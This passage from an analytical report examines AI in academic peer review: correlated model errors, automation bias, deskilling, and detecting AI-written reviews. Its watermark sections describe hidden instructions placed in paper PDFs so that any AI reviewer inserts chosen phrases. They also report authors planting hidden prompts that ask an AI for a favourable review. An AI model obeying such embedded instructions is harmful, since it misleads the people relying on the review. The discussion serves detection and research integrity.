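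The example also assumed that the AI gives everyone the same answer, but Leysen and colleagues found that two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model. Reviewers who each run the model separately therefore get some of the benefit of separate opinions. Suppose the AI can never find a tenth of all flaws and misses one in nine of the rest on any given run. One run still misses 20% of flaws, but three separate runs together miss only 10.1%. More runs would hardly help, because the share missed can't fall below 10%.

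How much diversity a panel loses also depends on the design of the AI system. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewing system of several cooperating AI agents. The system scored 0.31 on a measure of review diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees. Models given extra training to write reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02, so three reviewers using the same one would get almost the same review.

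An obvious remedy is for reviewers to use different models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can achieve. If two judges have error rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The chance that two judges both err can never exceed the error rate of the better judge. Gorbett and colleagues gave true and false claims to 15 models and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two AIs each miss 20% of flaws, choosing them from different families would, at these correlations, lower the chance that both miss a flaw from just under 10%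 to about 8%. Cutting each AI's miss rate from 20% to 15% would lower that chance more, to below 7% even at the higher correlation.

The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, and pairs from the same family 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Kohli also found little benefit. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers, and keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel from 2.2 effective judges to 1.9.

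This may be partly because good models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would fall for them too. Still, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had made them. Better models will therefore miss fewer flaws, but they may increasingly miss the same ones.

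Chen makes the strongest case for mixing models. When the models were of similar quality, a group with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model. Reviewers who use similarly good models from different companies are therefore somewhat safer than reviewers who all use the same one, but an institution still shouldn't count them as independent.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

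Much of the evidence on convergence in peer reviews themselves concerns how similar the texts are. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews into numerical representations of their content and language and measured how close these were, with 1 meaning identical. Among real reviews of different ICLR 2026 papers, the average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The difference is small, at 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time.

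The effect was much larger in a simulation in which AI reviewers wrote new reviews of 60 papers. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI wrote them and 0.811 when people did, a difference of 1.47 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a pair of human reviews about 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because the simulation compared reviews of the same paper and gave every AI the same type of instructions, while real reviewers use various tools and edit the output. The comparison group in the real data also included reviews that people had written with AI help, which would shrink the difference.

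Neither result is strong evidence about shared errors. One AI reviewer in the simulation used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. A stock phrase like that raises the similarity score even when the questions that follow are different. Two reviewers whose styles have nothing in common can also both overlook the untuned baseline. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) acknowledges that such measures may capture style instead of substance, and that more diversity need not mean better reviews. For example, three reviewers would appear diverse if each invented a different false objection.

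Comparing scores avoids the problem of style. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Two human readings of a paper correlated at about 0.20. The AI reviewers could agree more because they judge the same qualities as people do, but more precisely. In that case, their scores should correlate with human scores at about √(0.20 × 0.49), or 0.31. The lower observed figure suggests that they partly agree about something else, which could be a shared bias or a real merit that people overlook. The gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 60 papers.

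### Do reviewers still find different problems?

A more direct approach is to compare reviewers' criticisms. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had an AI model list every problem raised in almost 300,000 ICLR reviews and match the problems shared by reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%.

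| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems across three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The overlap between reviews nearly doubled in a year, but the number of different problems that authors were told about fell by only about one in twenty. Most of what a third reviewer wrote was still new in 2027.

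AI use probably explains part of the change. In 2026 and 2027, when a detector had flagged two reviews of the same paper as AI text, they overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews. Little of this gap seems to come from a common AI style making problems easier to match. When Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by at most 0.9 points. The gap also doesn't seem to arise because the detector picks out conventional reviewers who would raise the same problems anyway. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with high detector scores overlapped no more than others, apart from a negligible 0.2 points in 2023.

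Reviewers who choose to use AI may still differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as knowing less about the subject. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken their criticisms from an AI and written them up themselves, but this can't be detected from the text.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports a larger difference under controlled conditions. When researchers compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two different AI models, about 3% of pairs from two people, and 5% of pairs from a person and an AI. The AI models overlapped this much even though they came from three different companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, while people made almost nine on average. This limit would exaggerate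 how alike the AIs are if each used its five on the most obvious problems.

The 5% figure fits the three-reviewer example. Replacing one person with an AI barely reduced the variety of criticisms, but an all-AI panel lost much of it. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

Two reviewers who raise the same criticism may both be right, so shared criticisms are not evidence of shared errors. The panel loses when every member misses the same flaw, and researchers can measure that only with flaws they already know about. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors are independent, about 9 flaws should be missed by both. If 20 are missed by both, the correlation between their errors is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.52. None of the studies of real reviews above made this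 calculation, so the evidence that AI has made human panels miss more is indirect.

When nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking two AI judges about both a claim and its opposite, such as "A is faster than B" and "B is faster than A". A judge who accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two judges who do this share an error. The check gives only a minimum for how often judges share errors, because it misses cases where both accept only the false statement.

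### When the same mistake follows a paper

Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread among people with different expertise and partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data are likely to share biases. If most reviewers at a conference with thousands of papers used a model that never questions an untuned baseline, papers with that flaw would have an advantage across the whole conference.

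Separate institutions could make the same mistake too. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so not every rejection was a mistake. In peer review, authors whose paper is wrongly rejected usually submit it to another conference, but the second panel can correct the mistake only if it doesn't repeat the first panel's objection. If many conferences use the same AI, authors also have a reason to write for it instead of for their readers.

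## Checking whether people still judge when they start from an AI's answer

Many reviewers who use AI read its draft, compare it with the paper and then make up their own minds. In the three-reviewer example, a delegating reviewer repeats the AI's answer, so reviewers who check should do less harm than the example suggests. In experiments, people who start from an AI's answer catch some of its mistakes, but often fewer than they would have caught alone. Whether the AI's answer still improves their judgments overall depends mostly on whether they or the AI judged better to begin with, and on what the AI shows them.

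### Why checking is harder than it sounds

People's estimates tend to shift towards the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer who would have given a paper a 3 may settle on a 4 after reading that an AI gave it a 5.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. People may follow the machine's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made both mistakes. Their error rates reached about 55%, even when they had the information to catch the error. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

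People also check less when errors are rare, which can be rational. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or check it by working out the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of checking subtracts C. If the AI is right with probability P, following it is worth P on average and checking is worth 1 − C, so the recruiter checks only when P is below 1 − C. Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks every case and makes no mistakes. If its accuracy rises to 95%, the recruiter stops checking and gets 5% of cases wrong. The model exaggerates by assuming that checking always finds the truth, but it explains how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. The remaining errors may also harm the institution far more than they harm the recruiter.

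The last mechanism is that people lose skills they don't use. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. Stepping in takes the most skill, but people keep up their skill by doing the routine work.

### When the AI is wrong

Medicine offers some of the clearest tests, because researchers can often establish which patients were ill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.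 Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and no patient's health depended on these ratings, so the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

A second study tested what happens when an AI gives no prompt. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI.

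These figures allow a rough correction to the three-reviewer example, in which a person alone misses a flaw 30% of the time and the AI misses it 20% of the time. Suppose that reviewers who start from the AI's answer accept every flaw it reports and, like the screening readers, miss 61% of the flaws it overlooks. Each reviewer then misses 0.2 × 0.61, or about 12% of flaws, well below the 30% for a person alone. If the reviewers miss the overlooked flaws independently of one another, a panel of three misses 0.2 × 0.61³, or about 4.5%. Three reviewers working without the AI miss 2.7%, and three who copy it miss 20%. Checking the AI's answer would therefore remove most of the harm to the panel from copying the AI, though the 61% is weakly supported because it comes from only ten readers of mammograms.

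People can also do better overall with a good AI, even if its mistakes sometimes mislead them. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two human readers. The readers with AI support may well have done worse on the cases the AI got wrong.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong AI advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped somewhat. In a further experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought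 it came from AI or a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

### Whether a better AI makes people careless

Dell'Acqua tested the model of falling effort on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications to pick out the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, and they knew which one they had. All could earn a bonus for accuracy. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and judged more accurately than those with the better one. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

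The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Chance could explain the one-point gap between the two AIs, which was statistically significant only on a finer measure that included the recruiters' confidence. The instructions also praised the better AI more warmly, so the recruiters may have responded to the wording and not to the accuracy figure. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the differences in time and effort.

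Carelessness can't be the whole explanation either. Recruiters would have scored 85% if they had followed the better AI every time. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overruled it in at least one case in ten, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. An institution therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with the AI as proof of good judgement.

### When people and AI do better together

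*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

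When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). The first two rows below come from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and the last comes from a trial in Sánchez's review.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
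|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Choosing job applicants, weaker AI (Dell’Acqua) | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Choosing job applicants, better AI (Dell’Acqua) | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Diagnosing written cases with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. People who are worse than the AI often can't, so they overrule it in the wrong cases. An institution that must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons will care more about how people using AI compare with people working alone, and that comparison favours using AI.

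Most of those experiments predate current language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included the AI's performance alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

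The results may have been disappointing because most experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were given the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its answers and people got this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.30, though the range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Peer reviewers seldom find out whether their criticisms were right, so their situation is closer to that of the group without feedback.

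### What ICML's reviewers said about themselves

Reviewers at ICML 2026 gave a much more reassuring account. Of those who had used AI, 83.7% told Kim and colleagues that they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Most (76.2%) thought AI had improved their reviews, while 3.4% thought it had made them worse. But one reviewer said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and another did not feel that they completely owned their review. Such a change in judgement could be a correction, if the AI pointed out a real flaw that the reviewer had missed.

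We can't tell from these answers whether the checking worked. A reviewer who verifies every criticism in an AI's draft but overlooks the paper's untuned baseline can honestly report checking carefully, because they don't know what they missed. Reviewers also can't compare the finished review with the one they would have written without AI. About three-quarters (76.3%) said AI had saved them time, but the survey doesn't show whether they spent less time polishing sentences or reading the paper.

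Kim and colleagues warn that people can overestimate how much AI helps them. They also cite an experiment by Nihar Shah in which reviewers' self-rated confidence and expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews, measured by objective criteria such as the absence of false claims.

In the survey, 57.2% of AI users said that AI had made them more confident in their evaluations, but the reported gain did not show up in reviewers' confidence scores in ICML's randomised experiment. If AI raised a reviewer's score by half a point on average, the 22-percentage-point gap in AI involvement between the two policies should have made average confidence about 0.11 points higher for papers under the permissive policy. It was 0.02 points lower. AI may have raised confidence by too little to change a score on a five-point scale, and reviewers who use AI only when the rules allow it may differ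 from those who answered the survey.

### Forms of help that leave the judgement with the person

The most detailed test of different kinds of help is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

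Showing people the search results and quotations, without a verdict, worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that chance could explain. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. A debate format, with one AI argument for each side, neither helped nor misled people.

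This evidence is promising but not strong. The researchers tried nine forms of help, and only this one clearly raised overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. With nine attempts, the chance of getting at least one result that good by luck alone could be as high as 21%. A follow-up with more ratings per sentence also favoured evidence without a verdict, though some of its participants had already practised the task. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped the workers on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

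A peer-review tool built on this idea could show a reviewer the passages about how the researchers tuned each method and leave the reviewer to judge whether the comparison was fair. But the reviewer might never look at a passage the tool missed. None of these studies tested this idea on scientific papers.

People could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which this reduced over-reliance, but did not test it themselves. Several ICML respondents sensibly recommended forming a judgement first, but their advice is not evidence that it works. A possible drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. In the GPT-4 trial in the table, the researchers suspected that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions because these contradicted their first impression, though the researchers did not test this.

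Whatever those experiments show, having panel reviewers record their verdicts first gives the institution three opinions from before anyone consulted the AI, and lets it see who moved towards the AI's answer afterwards. If all three reviewers changed their score for a paper from 3 to 5, an area chair would know to ask why. This works only if the first verdicts are honest, and a reviewer who conceals AI use could conceal it at that stage too.

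People and AI can also divide the cases between them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when the AI's confidence was above 62% and left the other sentences to people. This got 89.3% of all the sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people. When the people also saw the AI's evidence, the figure was 91.3%. The method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this was a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

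### Whether unaided skill fades

Even if people judge well with AI, they may become worse at judging without it. Sánchez assesses the most direct evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study followed 19 experienced doctors who still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

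The fall of six percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, but the study was observational, so the two periods may have had different mixes of patients. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients at higher risk, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss would last.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

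The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline while AI was in use, though growing experience could have hidden a loss. Skill loss among experts is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one study, and none of this research concerned people who review documents.

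### What happens to new reviewers

Experienced reviewers who rely on AI could lose their skill at judging papers, and new reviewers may never develop it. Most early-career researchers in the Frontiers survey already used AI tools, so many may be learning to review with an AI's draft in front of them.

The medical evidence on learners is mildly encouraging. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI and 39.5% with it. After it was removed, they did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than at the start, allowing for differences between patients. However, each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners, and some did very few in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a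 retrospective study, reported that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later examinations, but it covered only six doctors, too few to settle the matter.

Relying on AI may harm reviewers' skills more than colonoscopists'. When an AI highlights a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor can check it immediately and learn what to look for. A new reviewer who reads an AI's list of flaws also learns what flaws look like, but gets no practice in finding them unaided and usually doesn't find out whether the list was right or complete. Because AI can improve a beginner's review straight away, neither the beginner nor the area chair has an obvious reason to worry.

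New reviewers could write down their own objections first and then compare them with the AI's. This would give them practice and some feedback, although the AI's list can be wrong or incomplete. The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular work without AI, much as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. If reviewers occasionally worked unaided on papers with known flaws, the results would also show whether they were learning to find flaws themselves.

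## Detecting delegation in a single review

A few wrongly flagged reviews may not matter much in an estimate for a whole conference, but each one could lead to a false accusation against a reviewer. ICML's watermark almost never flags a review wrongly, though a flag shows only that an AI processed the paper. Detectors flag many more reviews, and the best ones mostly make mistakes on reviews that people wrote themselves and had an AI polish. Neither method shows whether the reviewer or the AI judged the paper, so an institution that wants to know will usually have to ask the reviewer.

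### How ICML's watermark worked

ICML's organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The paper's PDF contained a hidden instruction for any AI to include both phrases in its review. A program then searched each review for its paper's two phrases. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only pointing it out.

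The organisers based the method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who wanted a test whose error rate did not depend on how people write. A test that looks for typical AI vocabulary will repeatedly flag a person who happens to like the word "commendable". It will also become less accurate as people pick up phrases from the AI text they read. A randomly drawn phrase avoids both problems. Suppose the dictionary has 1,000 phrases and a reviewer who never used AI happens to write four of them. The chance that the phrase drawn for the paper is among those four is 4 in 1,000, whatever the reviewer's style.

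### Why a false accusation was so unlikely

When a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, each check is another chance to accuse someone wrongly. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false flag in the whole pool.

The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to limit false flags across many reviews, divides the permitted error equally among them. If the organisers accept a 1% chance of any false flag among 10,000 reviews, each review is allowed a one-in-a-million chance. A phrase drawn from a dictionary of 110,000 can't meet that standard, so the organisers could never flag anyone.

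Rao and colleagues instead count how often dictionary phrases occur in the reviews. Call the total number of occurrences T and the number of phrases in the dictionary N. If people wrote all the reviews, each occurrence has a 1 in N chance of being the phrase drawn for that paper, so:

expected number of false flags = T / N

The probability of at least one false flag is at most this expected number. If T / N is too large, the organisers set aside the phrases or reviews that contribute most to T. They do this before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper, so the draw stays random.

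In one version of the test, the hidden text tells the AI to open with an invented citation made of a random surname and a year from 2014 to 2024. Of the 109,989 possible citations, about 320 appeared by coincidence in the 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, so the chance of even one false flag in that pool is at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%. Rao and colleagues mixed 100 watermarked AI reviews into this pool and into another of 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. When they allowed a 1% chance of any false flag, they caught all 100 in each pool and flagged no others. When they allowed only 0.1%, they caught 92.

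Hiding two phrases instead of one makes false flags much rarer. If an average honest review at ICML contained eight of the 170,000 phrases, a single hidden phrase would produce two or three false flags across the 53,000 reviews under the ban. With two phrases, there are about 14 billion possible pairs and an average review would contain only 28 of them, so the expected number of false flags falls to about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues report the same figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false flag.

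### What a flag proves

The two phrases are strong evidence that someone gave the paper to an AI and that some of the AI's output reached the review, but they don't show how much of the review came from the AI. They could appear in a review by someone who let an AI decide everything or by someone who rejected the AI's verdict but kept its opening paragraph. Agarwal and colleagues accept this, and say only that a flagged reviewer used an LLM "at some point".

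Under a complete ban, a match is enough to show that the reviewer broke the rule. Under ICML's permissive policy, reviewers could give the paper to an AI for help understanding it, so a match did not show whether they had done anything wrong. Kim and colleagues report that ICML ran the same search on those reviews but took no action. Finding no match proves even less, since the organisers call the method easy to circumvent.

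### The dispute at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Its rules let reviewers use chatbots for background research but not upload the papers, which are confidential. A watermark suits this rule well because giving the paper to an AI is the offence. But some reviewers noticed the hidden text, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports their objections.

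Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found instructions in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing. He thought the authors had planted them, so he rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit. His first reaction was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions asking an AI for a favourable review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such prompts have appeared in published papers, and ICML rejects submissions that contain them.

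Auer worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned of their mistake. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who had noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but this helps only reviewers who contact the committee. The organisers could have warned everyone in advance that they might add hidden text. They declined to discuss the prompts in detail because they thought doing so would make the prompts less effective. Their concern is fair, but ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught hundreds of people.

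Auer objects more broadly that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review, and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and led its use at ICML, replied that it is "viable and feasible". He says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without effort.

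Shah has an interest in defending his method, but his reply and Auer's complaint can both be right. Conscientious reviewers may resent the trap even if authors who receive careless AI reviews welcome it. Wrongly blaming papers is a more serious problem, because their authors had no part in the dispute.

The NeurIPS prompts asked for phrases that a person could easily write, such as "The claims of the paper". This does no harm if the organisers draw each paper's phrases at random from a large dictionary, but Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If every paper carried the same phrases, the guarantee that Rao and colleagues proved would not apply, and a reviewer could match them by accident. The committee won't give details, so reviewers can't check whether the phrases varied.

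### Detectors that judge the wording

A detector needs no cooperation from the AI and works on any review, including one that the reviewer wrote outside the conference's system. There are two main kinds. One measures how predictable each word is to a language model. AI tends to choose likely words, so predictable text looks AI-written. The other kind learns from examples what distinguishes human from AI writing. Pangram, for instance, learned from a very large collection of human texts and their AI-written counterparts.

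Yu, Luo and Madasu (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews and found it hard to identify AI text in any single review. Commercial detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on many kinds of text and found that Pangram made almost no errors in either direction. It was the only one that still caught AI text reliably when false positives (human texts flagged as AI-written) were kept to 0.5% or less.

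Saha and colleagues ran the most thorough test on reviews, trying Pangram and four other detectors. Their collection held 50,156 reviews. The table gives the results for their harder test set, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

| Detector | AI-written reviews caught | Polished human reviews classed as AI | Untouched human reviews classed as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97% to 99% | 3.1% | 0% |
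| GPTZero | 96% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 68% to 72% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 41% to 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 22% | 0.1% | 0% |

The bottom three are free tools that measure how predictable the text is. At these settings they rarely produce false positives, except for Fast-DetectGPT on polished reviews, but they miss many AI-written reviews.

In this study, the two commercial detectors mistook about 3% of polished reviews for AI-written ones, although Kim and colleagues summarise the study as showing that detectors do so "frequently". That error rate is low for a single review but high if a flag can lead to punishment. Pangram misclassified 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model, so an honest reviewer's risk of being wrongly flagged could depend heavily on which AI they used.

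The 3% figure also depends on careful polishing. Saha and colleagues told the AI to preserve the content, did not show it the paper, and discarded any result much longer than the original. Without these precautions, the AI often added its own points, and Pangram classed around 20% of the reviews as AI-written. A reviewer who uses AI without these precautions may sincerely believe that it only tidied the prose.

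Better detectors have not removed this difficulty. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a newer program that made no errors on the untouched human reviews from the same collection and caught nearly all the AI-written ones, but often labelled polished reviews as AI. Detectors are also poor at recognising mixed texts. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes dozens of informal trials in which he combined human and AI passages, and Pangram labelled every result either entirely human or entirely AI.

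Saha and colleagues conclude that a conference can't currently enforce a rule that permits only polishing, and Baumann and colleagues call ICML's two-policy system "impossible to enforce". A complete ban is easier to enforce, because a "mixed" result also counts as a violation. GPTZero classed 89.5% of the polished reviews as AI or mixed, so it would catch most polishing. But it also wrongly flagged 1% of the untouched reviews, which would come to 530 reviews in a pool of 53,000.

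### Detectors that compare ideas

A review's criticisms may show who did the judging even when its wording can't. Sem-Detect, the program by Duarte and colleagues, compares each of the reviewer's claims with its closest match in three AI reviews that give the paper the same score. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical match was about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and 0.64 for human ones. Polishing the human reviews barely changed their figure. The program combines these comparisons with measures of how predictable the wording is.

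This is closer to what an institution wants to know, but the results are not clearly better than Pangram's. Sem-Detect classed just under 3.5% of polished reviews and 0.66% of untouched human ones as AI-written. In a test without polished reviews, Duarte and colleagues set each program to flag only 0.1% of human reviews. Sem-Detect caught 76% of the AI-written reviews and Pangram's EditLens 61%, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

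Saha and colleagues tried a similar comparison, using 45 AI reviews of each paper, with less success. AI-written reviews were more similar to the AI references on average, but the scores of many human and AI reviews overlapped. Even their best version wrongly flagged 2% of untouched human reviews and 4% of polished ones. The two studies used different features and test reviews, so Sem-Detect may be the better method. But any method of this kind will tend to flag human reviewers who make obvious criticisms, which are often correct.

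Sem-Detect can also leave a review unclassified when its confidence is low. When Duarte and colleagues accepted only verdicts with at least 80% confidence, the program classified 79% of reviews and got 94.7% of those right, and a person would have to check the rest. They advise using the program as "one signal among many".

### How many of the flags are wrong

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human-written review in 1,000. If it checks 53,000 reviews, all written by humans, it will flag about 53, probably from almost as many reviewers. All the resulting accusations would be false, even though the detector classified 99.9% of the reviews correctly.

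The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-written reviews are. As before, p is the share of reviews that an AI wrote, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other reviews that it wrongly flags:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

The table applies this to 53,000 reviews with s at 98%. An f of 0.1% represents a very good detector checking reviews written without AI. An f of 3% is close to what Saha and colleagues found for AI-polished reviews.

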